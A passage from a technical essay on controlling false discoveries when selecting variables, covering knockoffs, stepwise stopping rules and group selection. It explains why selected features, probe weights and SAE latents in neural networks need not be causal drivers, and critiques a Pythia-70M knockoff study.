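Candès and colleagues extend the method to responses that depend on the variables in any way. In this version, called model-X knockoffs, a variable is null if the response is independent of it given all the other variables. In linear and logistic regression, a variable is null exactly when its coefficient in the full model is zero, provided that no variable can be perfectly predicted from the others.

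Outside those models, the two definitions can differ. One of their examples has two fair coin flips and a response that equals 1 when exactly one coin lands heads. Each coin is independent of the response on its own, and a linear regression on both gives coefficients of zero. But the two coins together determine the response, so both are real discoveries under the conditional-independence definition.

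If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, each would be independent of the output given the other, so both would be null and selecting the one that drives the output would count as a false discovery. Candès and colleagues regard such cases as a subtlety, because any noise in the relationship between the two features, however small, makes the classification sensible again. Even with that noise, a procedure has almost no power to tell near-duplicates apart.

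This generality requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the candidates, but nothing about how the response depends on them. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge. The shift is worthwhile when the experimenter controls the candidates or has many unlabelled observations of them. The procedure then works with any number of variables, and almost any prediction method can supply the importance scores. When the distribution is unknown, analysts often approximate it by matching only the means and covariances, and the exact guarantee no longer applies. Organ and colleagues cite work showing that a misspecified distribution can reduce power or inflate the FDR. This matters for neural networks because Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs to select 129 SAE latents.

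### Stopping a stepwise search

Fithian and colleagues instead aim to find the simplest model in a stepwise sequence that the data do not contradict, so they test the complete null.

At each step, stepwise regression picks the candidate variable with the largest t-statistic. The largest of many t-statistics is often high by chance, so an ordinary p-value isn't valid for it. The max-t test instead simulates responses from the current model, holding fixed the variables selected so far and their fitted relation to the response, and records the largest t-statistic among the remaining candidates in each simulation. The p-value is the share of simulations in which this maximum is at least as large as the observed one.

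A stopping rule called ForwardStop turns the sequence of p-values into a selected set. It keeps the first k variables, where k is the largest number for which

−(1/k) × [log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₖ)] ≤ α

A p-value near 0 adds almost nothing to the sum, while a p-value from a true null adds 1 on average. So the left-hand side estimates the share of steps at which the null was true.

They apply this to data on 442 diabetes patients, with disease progression after one year as the response. The 64 candidate variables are ten measurements, such as age, body-mass index and blood pressure, together with their squares and products. With a target of 10%, ForwardStop selects eight variables. The average after eight steps is about 0.07, but the ninth p-value is 0.94, which adds 2.8 to the sum and raises the average to about 0.37. The eighth variable, the square of blood glucose, has a p-value of 0.32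 and is selected because the earlier p-values were so small. ForwardStop controls an average over the list, so a selected variable has not necessarily passed a test of its own.

With p-values from an older method, the saturated-model test, the same rule selects only three variables. This method gives every observation its own mean and tests the incremental null. Doing so requires holding more of the data fixed, which reduces power when two strong variables are candidates to enter at the same step. In one example, two uncorrelated variables have estimated effects of 2.9 and 2.5 standard errors. The max-t approach gives the larger effect a p-value of 0.007. The saturated-model test holds the smaller effect fixed at 2.5. Its p-value is 0.3, the probability under the null that the larger effect is at least 2.9 given that it exceeds 2.5.

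The difference between eight variables and three reflects more than a gain in power, because the two tests concern different hypotheses and the complete null is easier to reject. Fithian and colleagues consider a case where an irrelevant variable enters first, before a variable with a strong real effect. The incremental null is true, and the saturated-model test rejects it at the nominal 5% rate. Their test rejects the complete null about half the time. Those rejections are correct because the model without the real variable is wrong, but they are not evidence for the variable that entered.

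ForwardStop's guarantee also requires the p-values from true nulls to be independent of each other and of the p-values from false nulls. Max-t p-values meet this condition because the simulation at each step holds fixed everything that determined the earlier p-values. Saturated-model p-values are generally dependent, and in the example with two variables, the correlation between the two p-values is −0.48 when neither variable has an effect.

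The combination of max-t and ForwardStop controls the expected share of steps taken after the model was already correct, which is different from both the full-model FDR and the FVR. In the simulation with seven real effects, the 40 candidates were correlated at 0.3 and the target was 5%. The procedure found 6.53 of the seven on average, and its error rate for the complete null was 2.3%. No theorem guarantees that it keeps the full-model FDR at or below the target, and in this simulation that rate was 8.0%.

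### Estimating and controlling the FVR

G'Sell and colleagues propose a simple estimate of the FVR for stepwise regression:

1. Split the observations at random into two halves.
2. Run stepwise regression on one half to get an order of entry.
3. On the other half, use an ordinary t-test at each step to test whether the new variable improves on the variables before it. These p-values are valid because this half played no part in the selection.
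4. For a model with k variables, count the p-values above a cutoff λ among the first k steps and divide by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, this doubles the count, because half of the p-values from true nulls should exceed 0.5.
5. Divide by k, and average the result over many random splits.

The estimate can err on the side of caution by being too high. A weak but useful variable sometimes has a p-value above 0.5, and the method counts it as false. Selecting variables with only half the data also produces more mistakes than using all of it would.

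The estimate can also be too low, because step 3 tests the incremental null. Suppose the proxy enters before the driver. Both improve the model when they enter, so with enough data both p-values are small and the estimate is 0, although the final set {1,2} has an FVP of 1/2. If the driver enters first, the estimate is right on average. If the proxy entered first in 40% of the splits, the averaged estimate would be about 0.3 instead of 0.5. In general, t variables that enter too early can lower the estimate by as much as t/k.

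G'Sell and colleagues produced this bias in a low-noise simulation with five groups of three variables, correlated at 0.95 within each group. It appeared mainly late in the sequence, and they consider it weak in practice. They also warn that it could affect other methods that test variables in order of entry, especially if the order is arbitrary. Strong correlation makes wrong orders more likely, so the estimate is least trustworthy in the setting that motivated the FVR.

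Estimating the FVR does not guarantee control of it, and G'Sell and colleagues wrote in 2013 that control needed more work. Adding ForwardStop to the saturated-model test does not provide that control, because the test's p-values are dependent. Even with independent p-values, ForwardStop would limit errors counted as variables enter the model rather than errors in the final set.

Knockoff+ does control the FVR in finite samples, though indirectly. A variable can be false under the selected-model criterion but true under the full-model one only if its own coefficient exactly cancels what it absorbs from unselected variables. Apart from such exact cancellation, every selected-model mistake is also a full-model mistake. The FVP of a set is then never larger than its FDP, so a procedure that keeps the FDR below 10% also keeps the FVR below 10%. But this does not help an analyst who chose the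 FVR to accept a good proxy, because the procedure is still designed to exclude proxies and loses power by doing so. A method that targeted the FVR directly would be useful because it could allow more selections.

### Estimating the FDR of any procedure

Many analysts choose a model for its predictions and then want to know how many of its variables were falsely selected. *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* gives an estimator of the full-model FDR for any selection procedure, including the lasso and stepwise regression.

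The method estimates the FDR by adding up a contribution from each candidate variable. To calculate the contribution of variable j, it assumes that j's full-model coefficient is zero, holds fixed the relation of all the other variables to the response, simulates the rest of the data, and reruns the selection many times. It records 1/R for each run that selects j, where R is the number of variables selected in that run, and 0 for each run that doesn't. The average is the contribution j would make to the FDR if its coefficient were zero. The method then drops the variables whose ordinary full-model p-value is 0.1 or less, since most of them probably have nonzero coefficients, and divides the remaining contributions by 0.9 to compensate for any variables with zero coefficients that it dropped by chance.

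Under the assumptions of an ordinary t-test, the expected value of the estimate is never below the true FDR, because each false variable's contribution is right on average and a real variable can only add to the total. The excess is small if most real variables have p-values below 0.1. This may not hold when variables are strongly correlated, because the standard errors are larger.

The earlier lasso simulation shows why such an estimate is useful. Researchers usually choose how many variables a lasso keeps by cross-validation, which measures prediction error on held-out data. With independent predictors, the model with the lowest cross-validation error had a high FDR, but the simplest model within one standard error of it, a common rule-of-thumb choice, had a reasonably low one. With correlated predictors, every accurate model had an FDR above 40%, and the cross-validation curves did not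 reveal this difference. The FDR estimate was accurate in both cases.

The estimate also counts variables with negligible effects almost as if they had none, because it changes smoothly with the coefficients. The FDR itself is exactly 0 when every coefficient differs even slightly from zero, because no selection is then formally false. The estimate may be closer to what an analyst wants to know.

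### Selecting groups instead of variables

Candès and colleagues accept that a genetic proxy is useful because it points to the right region, but they object that counting it as a true discovery changes what the FDR means. Each discovery is then a region, but the procedure still counts individual variants. Suppose a list has ten variants, nine from one region with a real effect and one from a region with none. The proportion of false discoveries is 10% when counting variants and 50% when counting regions.

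Group selection avoids this mismatch by testing whether a group contains any real effect, which is much easier than testing the separate effects of near-duplicates. Correlation between the driver and the proxy makes each coefficient hard to estimate, but a joint test only has to show that the pair predicts the output, which the pair does very well.

The analyst still needs to choose the groups. Organ and colleagues use the correlations between predictors to build a hierarchy of clusters, from single variables up to large sets. The clustering does not use the response, so it does not bias the tests that follow.

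Organ and colleagues' selection rule generalizes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value up to a cutoff c. With m tests, at most mc true nulls should fall below the cutoff on average, so the procedure sets c to the largest value for which mc is no more than a fraction q of the rejections. Organ and colleagues replace the number of rejections with their weighted count of discoveries and adjust the cutoff for different kinds of dependence between the p-values. They also require the rejections to be consistent, so if the procedure selects X₁ alone, it must also reject the null hypothesis for {X₁, X₂}.

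Earlier methods did something similar while controlling a stricter error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery. Meinshausen's 2008 method, for example, starts with the largest cluster and tests smaller ones only inside clusters it has already selected. Organ and colleagues knew of no previous method that did this for sets of variables while controlling the FDR. They attribute the delay to the difficulty of counting discoveries, which is necessary for controlling the FDR but not the stricter error rate. Other researchers have adapted knockoffs to control the FDR at several fixed levels of detail at once, but clusters built from correlations do not naturally form such levels.

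Selecting a group protects the analyst from naming the wrong member, but it doesn't help if the feature that affects the score is missing from the candidate list. If the film-review experimenter never recorded words of praise, a cluster of two proxies for them could count as a true discovery even though editing either proxy would not change the score.

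## What the two criteria say about causes

Both criteria are defined by the joint distribution of the candidates and the response. A researcher who plans to steer or ablate a feature needs to know its intervention effect, which is a different quantity. The criteria can disagree with the intervention effect even when every coefficient is known exactly, so the cases below leave out sampling error.

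*Discussion* (2014), a comment on a significance test for the lasso, traces part of the confusion to textbook wording. A regression coefficient is the change in the predicted response when one predictor changes and the others stay fixed, but many textbooks describe it as the change in the response itself. The two changes are equal only if the regression includes every confounder, meaning every variable that affects both the predictor and the response.

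Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to make the same distinction. The lowest rung covers questions about association, the middle rung the effects of a change, and the top rung what a change would have done to one particular input. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. The full-model and selected-model criteria both belong on the lowest rung.

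### When a coefficient is also an effect

Under the right assumptions, a coefficient can still be read as an effect. Shimokawa (2025) works out these assumptions in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* for linear models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its immediate causes plus an error term. The central idea is a back-door path, a chain of causal links between a predictor and the response that starts with an arrow pointing into the predictor. In the film-review network, one such path runs from exclamation marks back to the reviewer's enthusiasm, forward to words of praise, and on to the score. Exclamation marks and the score are associated along this path, but the marks do not influence the score. Including words of praise in the regression blocks the path.

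Shimokawa proves that all the coefficients in a regression are causal effects if, for each predictor, the other predictors block every back-door path to the response. For a full-model coefficient, this comes to roughly the following:

- Any common cause of a listed feature and the output is itself on the list, or affects the output only through features that are.
- The output does not affect any listed feature.
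- The recorded values are the features themselves. If the list has only a noisy version of a driver, the driver counts as missing.
- The output is linear in the features, and no listed feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

The coefficient is then the effect of editing one feature while holding the other listed features fixed, so it leaves out any effect that passes through them. For a single coefficient, Shimokawa gives a weaker condition and proves that it is both necessary and sufficient, apart from exact coincidences among the parameters.

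Knockoffs without a linear model also need extra assumptions to support causal claims, because they test whether a variable is independent of the response given the other candidates. Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, show that rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of a direct effect if either the candidates include every cause of the response or the missing causes are independent of the variable given the other candidates. They also assume that the response does not influence the candidates, which is safe in genetics because people have their genes before they develop a disease. They call the assumptions strong. Including every cause is often unrealistic, and the independence condition holds in randomized experiments but is hard to justify elsewhere without special knowledge of the subject. *Linking a predictive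 model to causal effect estimation* (2023) similarly requires the data to contain all direct causes of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects.

A neural network meets some of these conditions more easily than a population of patients does. Within one pass through the network, the output is a fixed function of all the activations in a layer, so a list of them all omits no driver. The output also cannot affect earlier activations. But the function is not linear, and a layer has so many activations that the data may not show how the output depends on each.

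Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this last problem. Natural inputs show how a network responds to changes only in the directions in which its activations vary. We could change the network's response in any other direction by any amount without changing a single recorded output, so the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their evaluation data, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so its activations varied in at most ten independent directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

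### An audit of stated assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether interpretability papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to settle a causal claim. In the larger of their audits, two people coded 30 papers, and neither found a section dedicated to these assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation measure, such as the size of an ablation effect, to support a causal claim without separately stating what else had to be true. The count is 19 if the coders' disagreements are settled strictly and 26 if they are settled permissively.

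This evidence is fairly thin. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract does not reliably show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.26. A smaller audit of ten papers, coded by only one person, included searches of the main text. It also found no dedicated section on assumptions, but six of the ten papers discussed them partially.

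Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, because a paper can state its assumptions in ordinary prose without one. Lin and Liu take this standard from econometrics, where authors are expected to say early on what would justify a causal reading. Many of the audited methods edit the network instead of regressing on its activations, and they need different assumptions, for example that an edit does not activate a parallel pathway. The audit supports the view that interpretability has no settled habit of stating assumptions, but it does not show how often researchers misread a coefficient as an effect.

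### A proxy selected in place of its driver

In the original film-review example, the driver x₁ is on the candidate list, but the procedure selects only the proxy x₂. This selection is an error under the full-model criterion but correct under the selected-model criterion, even though editing x₂ does not change the output.

The full-model criterion gives the right causal answer here because the example satisfies every assumption above. The only driver is on the list and measured without noise, and conditioning on it blocks the back-door path from the proxy. The selected-model criterion accepts a feature that helps predict the outcome even though editing that feature would not change it.

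Guo and colleagues split the gap between the forecast and the effect exactly into three terms. One can arise when the output is a nonlinear function of the activations, and another when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together across inputs. Both are zero here, because the output is linear and the edit is always one unit. The third, the omitted-variable term, compares how the features move together in the data with how they move under the edit. In the data, a one-unit rise in x₂ comes with an average rise of 0.95 in x₁, but the edit leaves x₁ unchanged. Since the output has a slope of 1 in x₁, the omitted-variable term is 0.95, which is the whole gap.

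Guo and colleagues also give an example from a real language model, Gemma-2-9B, which continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A feature-importance method that allows for correlation between latents selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Because they picked this example after their main analysis, it shows that a latent's rank and its effect can be mismatched, but not how often this happens. The top latent may have been a proxy in the sense used here, but the example does not establish that.

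### A driver missing from the list

If x₂ is the only candidate, its coefficient is 0.95 under both criteria. Both accept the proxy, and editing it still has no effect.

More data do not help, because the estimate settles ever more firmly on 0.95. More candidates do not necessarily help either. Suppose the list has ten proxies, each correlated with the missing driver at 0.95, and the parts that the driver does not explain are independent. Any two proxies then correlate at 0.95², or 0.9025. By symmetry they share one coefficient b, which satisfies

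b(1 + 9 × 0.9025) = 0.95

so b is about 0.10. If a procedure selects all ten, it has made ten true discoveries under both criteria. The regression forecasts that raising all ten by one unit would raise the output by about 1.04, but the true change is 0.

A longer list can even lead the full-model criterion to accept a feature that has no effect on the output. Suppose the output equals an unlisted feature b, and the list contains a feature a that is independent of b and has no effect on the output. On its own, a has a coefficient of 0. If the list also includes s = a + b, which the network computes from a and b, then the output equals s − a, and the full-model coefficients are 1 for s and −1 for a. The full-model criterion now accepts a, which is neither a driver nor correlated with the output. The selected-model criterion still rejects a if a procedure selects it alone, but accepts both a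 and s if the procedure selects both.

This can happen with real data too. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses the finding that infants of smokers had a higher risk of dying than infants of non-smokers, but a lower risk among infants with a low birth weight. Smoking probably does not protect these infants. If a low-weight infant's mother does not smoke, the low weight must have another cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous. Birth weight corresponds to s, and the unrecorded causes correspond to b.

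*Higher-order least squares* (2021) develops tests of whether the data contradict a linear causal model, focusing mainly on hidden confounding. Some of these tests identify which coefficients should not be read as effects. But no such test can detect that x₂ is a proxy if the features are jointly normal, because the part of the output that x₂ does not explain is then independent of x₂, exactly as it would be if x₂ were a driver and the rest were noise.

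Li and colleagues instead use several data sets, or environments. They reason that a spurious association depends on how the candidates correlate with the missing cause, which may vary between environments, while a real effect should persist. Their method controls the FDR for the claim that an association holds in every environment. Running knockoffs separately in each environment and keeping the common discoveries does not control it. In the film-review example, a second collection of reviews in which praise and exclamation marks were unrelated would expose the proxy, because its coefficient there would be 0. A collection in which they correlated at 0.3 would not, because the coefficient would be 0.3 and the association would still be present in both collections.

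### A noisy record of the driver

A driver can also be on the list in a form that is not an adequate substitute for the driver itself. Suppose the list contains x₂ and a noisy record of the driver, w = x₁ + e, where e has variance 0.25 and is independent of both features. The reliability of w, the share of its variance that comes from the driver, is 1/1.25, or 0.8, which psychologists conventionally regard as acceptable.

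The output is still x₁. The record w has a variance of 1.25, a covariance of 1 with the output and a covariance of 0.95 with x₂. In the regression of the output on both, the coefficients satisfy

1.25b_w + 0.95b₂ = 1  0.95b_w + b₂ = 0.95

Multiplying the second equation by 0.95 and subtracting it from the first leaves 0.3475b_w = 0.0975. The noisy driver's coefficient is about 0.28, so the proxy's is 0.95 × (1 − 0.28), or about 0.68.

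If a procedure selects w and x₂, both criteria accept the proxy, x₂, with a coefficient of 0.68. If it selects x₂ alone, they accept it again, with a coefficient of 0.95. Editing the proxy has no effect in either case. When both variables are selected, the proxy has a larger coefficient than w because it measures the driver more accurately. Dividing x₂ by 0.95 gives the driver plus noise with a variance of about 0.11, less than half the variance of the noise in w.

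For noise of variance v, the same algebra gives

b_w = 0.0975/(0.0975 + v)  b₂ = 0.95v/(0.0975 + v)

The proxy's coefficient is zero only when v is zero, so with any noise the proxy meets the full-model criterion. Once v exceeds about 0.10, the proxy has the larger coefficient. This matters for SAE latents, which may record a driver only approximately.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days of data, using people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of 0.4, in place of the recorded temperature. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the ratings reduced the correlation only to 0.33, which was still highly significant, while controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02.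 The association remained significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

They also show that larger samples make this error more likely, because the population coefficient is not zero and a larger study detects it more often. In one example with 30,000 observations, the confounder's correlation with each of the other two variables was only 0.2. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% still wrongly found a separate contribution 76% of the time at a reliability of 0.4, and 25% of the time at 0.8. Perfect control of the full-model FDR would not prevent this error, because such a discovery is true under the full-model definition.

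In their results, the error rate was highest at moderate reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happened because the predictor and the confounder were given the same reliability. When both are very noisy, any association is hard to detect. When only the confounder's reliability varies, a better measurement of it always leaves less spurious association. The film-review example is consistent with this, since the proxy's coefficient rises steadily with v.

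Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can allow for unreliable measurements. In this example, an analyst who knew v could subtract 0.25 from the variance of w, and the two equations would give 1 for the driver and 0 for the proxy. For a feature learned from a network, the analyst may have no good estimate of v, and the error need not be independent noise.

### An upstream cause and its mediator

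In the three cases so far, the selected feature has no effect and the only danger is accepting it. The full-model criterion can also reject a feature that does have one. Suppose an early layer of the film-review network contains a feature x₀ that responds to superlatives, and the network uses it to compute x₁:

x₁ = 0.95x₀ + u

Here x₀ has variance 1, and u is independent of x₀ with variance 0.0975, so x₁ also has variance 1. The output is still x₁. Raising x₀ by one unit and letting the rest of the computation run raises x₁, and therefore the output, by 0.95. The effect of x₀ passes entirely through x₁, so x₁ is a mediator.

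Suppose both features are on the list and a procedure selects only x₀. In the full model, the coefficients are 0 for x₀ and 1 for x₁, so x₀ is a false selection under the full-model criterion, even though it is a real cause. In the selected model, the coefficient of x₀ is 0.95, so x₀ is a true selection under the selected-model criterion. This coefficient also equals the effect of intervening on x₀.

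The zero in the full model also has a causal meaning, but a different one. If an experimenter raises x₀ and holds x₁ at its old value, the output does not change. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) call a mediator a bad control when the aim is to estimate a variable's total effect, because adjusting for the mediator blocks that effect. In their longer 2022 article, they add that the adjustment is appropriate for estimating the effect with the mediator held fixed, provided that no unrecorded variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Steering and ablation normally let later layers respond, so researchers who use them usually want the total effect.

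A candidate list that pools features from several layers may contain many causes and their mediators. The full-model criterion will then favour the features closest to the output and reject the earlier features that cause them. One precaution is to take all the candidates from a single layer, because the network does not compute features in the same layer from one another.

When the mediator is measured with noise, the coefficient need not equal either the total effect or the effect with the mediator held fixed. If the list contains x₀ and w, the noisy record of x₁, the same algebra as before gives x₀ a coefficient of 0.68. Its total effect is 0.95, and its effect with x₁ held fixed is 0. Shimokawa classes this as a form of post-treatment bias, which comes from adjusting for something the cause affects.

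This case closely resembles the first one. The upstream cause x₀ and the proxy x₂ each have variance 1, and each correlates at 0.95 with x₁ and with the output. If the variables are jointly normal, the two data sets have exactly the same distribution. Any criterion that depends only on this distribution must treat x₀ and x₂ alike, even though editing x₀ changes the output by 0.95 and editing x₂ does not change it. The full-model criterion rejects both, so it is wrong about the cause, while the selected-model criterion accepts both and is wrong about the proxy. Zoh and colleagues note more generally that confounding, mediation and plain correlation between predictors can all produce the same correlation matrix and call for the same statistical test.

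Telling a cause from a proxy requires information from outside the data. Knowing the order of the layers is not enough, because a proxy can also be in an early layer. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet. The equivalent test in a network is to raise the feature by one unit and see whether the output changes.

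The table gives the coefficient and verdict for one selected feature in each case, next to the change in the output when an experimenter raises that feature by one unit.

| Selected feature | Situation | Full-model criterion | Selected-model criterion | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Driver on the list, not selected | 0, false | 0.95, correct | 0 |
| Proxy | Driver missing from the list | 0.95, correct | 0.95, correct | 0 |
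| Proxy | Noisy driver on the list, also selected | 0.68, correct | 0.68, correct | 0 |
| Upstream cause | Mediator on the list, not selected | 0, false | 0.95, correct | 0.95 |

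## Probes: features that predict a label

A probe's predictors are the activations at one layer, and its response is usually a label that people supply. In the cases above, the response was the network's own output.

### The label and the output

When the response is a human label, both criteria concern how the activations relate to that label, and the calculation uses nothing the network does after the probed layer. Deleting all the later layers, or replacing them with layers that called every review positive, would not change any coefficient or the FDP and FVP of any selected set.

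Suppose the film-review network has two more features, uncorrelated with each other and with the first two. Feature x₃ responds to star ratings that reviewers mention in the text, but the later layers ignore it. Feature x₄ responds to the length of the review, which the later layers wrongly add to the score. Let the output and a numerical label be

output = x₁ + x₄  label = x₁ + x₃

| Feature | Coefficient when predicting the label | Coefficient when predicting the output | Change in output when raised by one unit |
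|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, words of praise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂, exclamation marks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, star ratings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄, review length | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the response is the label, a procedure that makes no errors selects x₁ and x₃. Its FDP and FVP are both 0, but x₃ has no effect on the score. The procedure also misses x₄, which may be the most useful feature to find because it is a fault in the network. When the response is the network's output, the same procedure selects x₁ and x₄. An analyst studying the network's behaviour should therefore start with the output as the response, although the coefficients can still differ from intervention effects for the reasons in the previous section.

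### Filters and patterns

Even as a guide to where the information about a label is, a probe's weights can mislead. Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d  x₂ = d

Suppose one channel records s + d and a second records only d, where s is the signal of interest, such as which of two tasks a person is performing, and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although that channel contains none of the signal. The same could happen when probing a network for sentiment if one feature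 mixed sentiment with review length and another recorded only length.

Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter. They contrast it with a pattern, which records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a decoder with weights w and output ŝ, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If s and d are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4, the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so the pattern correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

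The filter and the pattern each match one of the criteria for a false selection. The filter contains the full-model coefficients, so x₂ is a correct selection under the full-model criterion. The pattern gives each channel's covariance with the decoded signal, which for a least-squares decoder is proportional to the channel's covariance with the label. A channel with a zero in the pattern is therefore a false selection under the marginal criterion. Under the selected-model criterion, x₂ is a false selection on its own but a correct one when x₁ is also selected, as in the birth-weight example.

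A linear classifier can even give an uninformative channel more weight than an informative one. In a second example, two classes differ only in the mean of the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. The second channel improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in the first.

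Patterns do not identify drivers either. In the original film-review example, the filter for predicting the output is (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0.95), so the proxy's entry is almost as large as the driver's. A pattern is better for finding where sentiment shows up, but building a decoder requires the filter.

### Knockoffs on sentiment labels

Enkhbayar describes the Pythia-70M study as the first application of model-X knockoffs to this kind of interpretability research. The study used layer 3 activations on 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, and tested the 512 most active latents. Enkhbayar made a knockoff of each latent and fitted a lasso-penalized logistic regression to the resulting 1,024 columns. Each latent's statistic W was its absolute coefficient minus that of its knockoff, and Enkhbayar selected the 129 latents with a W of at least 0.158. With 129 selections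 and a target FDR of 10%, the knockoff+ formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or below.

The study probably found real associations. If no latent had helped to predict the label and the knockoffs had been exact, at most about half of the 512 statistics should have been positive, but 332 were.

Enkhbayar describes the selected latents as "computationally relevant to the behaviors we care about". The experiment cannot support this, because it used the human label as the response, did not analyze Pythia-70M's next-word predictions, and did not edit any latent. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the limitations section that a statistical association with the task does not necessarily imply causal importance, and suggests adding interventions.

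The weaker claim that the 129 latents help predict sentiment has better support, but it needs qualification. Enkhbayar approximated the joint distribution of the candidates as Gaussian, but SAE latents are far from Gaussian, because most of them are exactly zero on many inputs. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, whereas a Gaussian copy would almost never be exactly zero. The finite-sample guarantee therefore does not apply, although the paper states that it holds for any underlying distribution. The effect may be small, because a penalized regression depends heavily on means and covariances, which the knockoffs match approximately. A simulation with artificial labels, where the analyst knows which latents are irrelevant, could measure the effect.

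The comparison also covers only the 512 candidates. A selected latent could be a proxy for one of the 32,256 less active latents that Enkhbayar dropped. It could also work like the second channel in Haufe and colleagues' example, cancelling noise in other latents without itself carrying information about sentiment. Knockoffs count both kinds of latent as true discoveries.

The results are even weaker evidence about the latents that were not selected. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents represent noise or spurious correlations, but knockoffs can miss real associations among near-duplicates, especially when every latent has the same value of s, as here. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative W statistics as a sign of misleading latents, although irrelevant latents should have a negative W as often as a positive one.

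Two other figures in the paper are weaker evidence than they look. The first is a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40, which is the mean W of the selected latents divided by the mean absolute W of the rest. Selecting the top quarter of any list by W raises this ratio. Pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2, which is within the range of 2 to 3 that the paper treats as meaningful. The second is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the same sentences the classifier was trained on, so it would probably be lower on new sentences. The paper also attributes this accuracy to the 129 selected latents in one place and to all 512 latents with their knockoffs in another.

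### Random networks and random labels

A probe can succeed because the network has learned something or because the input already made the label easy to predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates these explanations with a test that uses random networks. The experimenters trained a sentiment probe on each layer of an ordinary BERT model, using 1,000 sentences, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They then calculated

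p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe did at least as well) / 101

Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the 5% level, this means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might have found a difference there.

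The experimenters ran the same test on parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the first layer, and it remains after passing through random layers. The test therefore measures the information that training added, whereas a comparison with guessing would measure all the part-of-speech information in a layer.

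A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, randomized only the layers above them, and used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and this fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers. Probes on the final trained layers did clearly better than those on the random ones, so training those layers had added some spatial structure.

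Enkhbayar's study would benefit from the same control. Running the whole procedure on a Pythia model with random weights would show how many selections to expect without training. The results for random BERT networks suggest that this number need not be close to zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a finding that SAEs recover apparently interpretable latents from random networks.

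An older control randomizes the labels instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random part-of-speech label and kept the same label every time the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

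Their probes used activations from ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe identified the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random ones with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could also learn random labels from the same activations. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

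*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that selectivity can be misleading. The paper's own type of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe compared, although another test in the paper found the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain a random labelling. A random label that depends only on the word is easy to recover from activations that identify the word.

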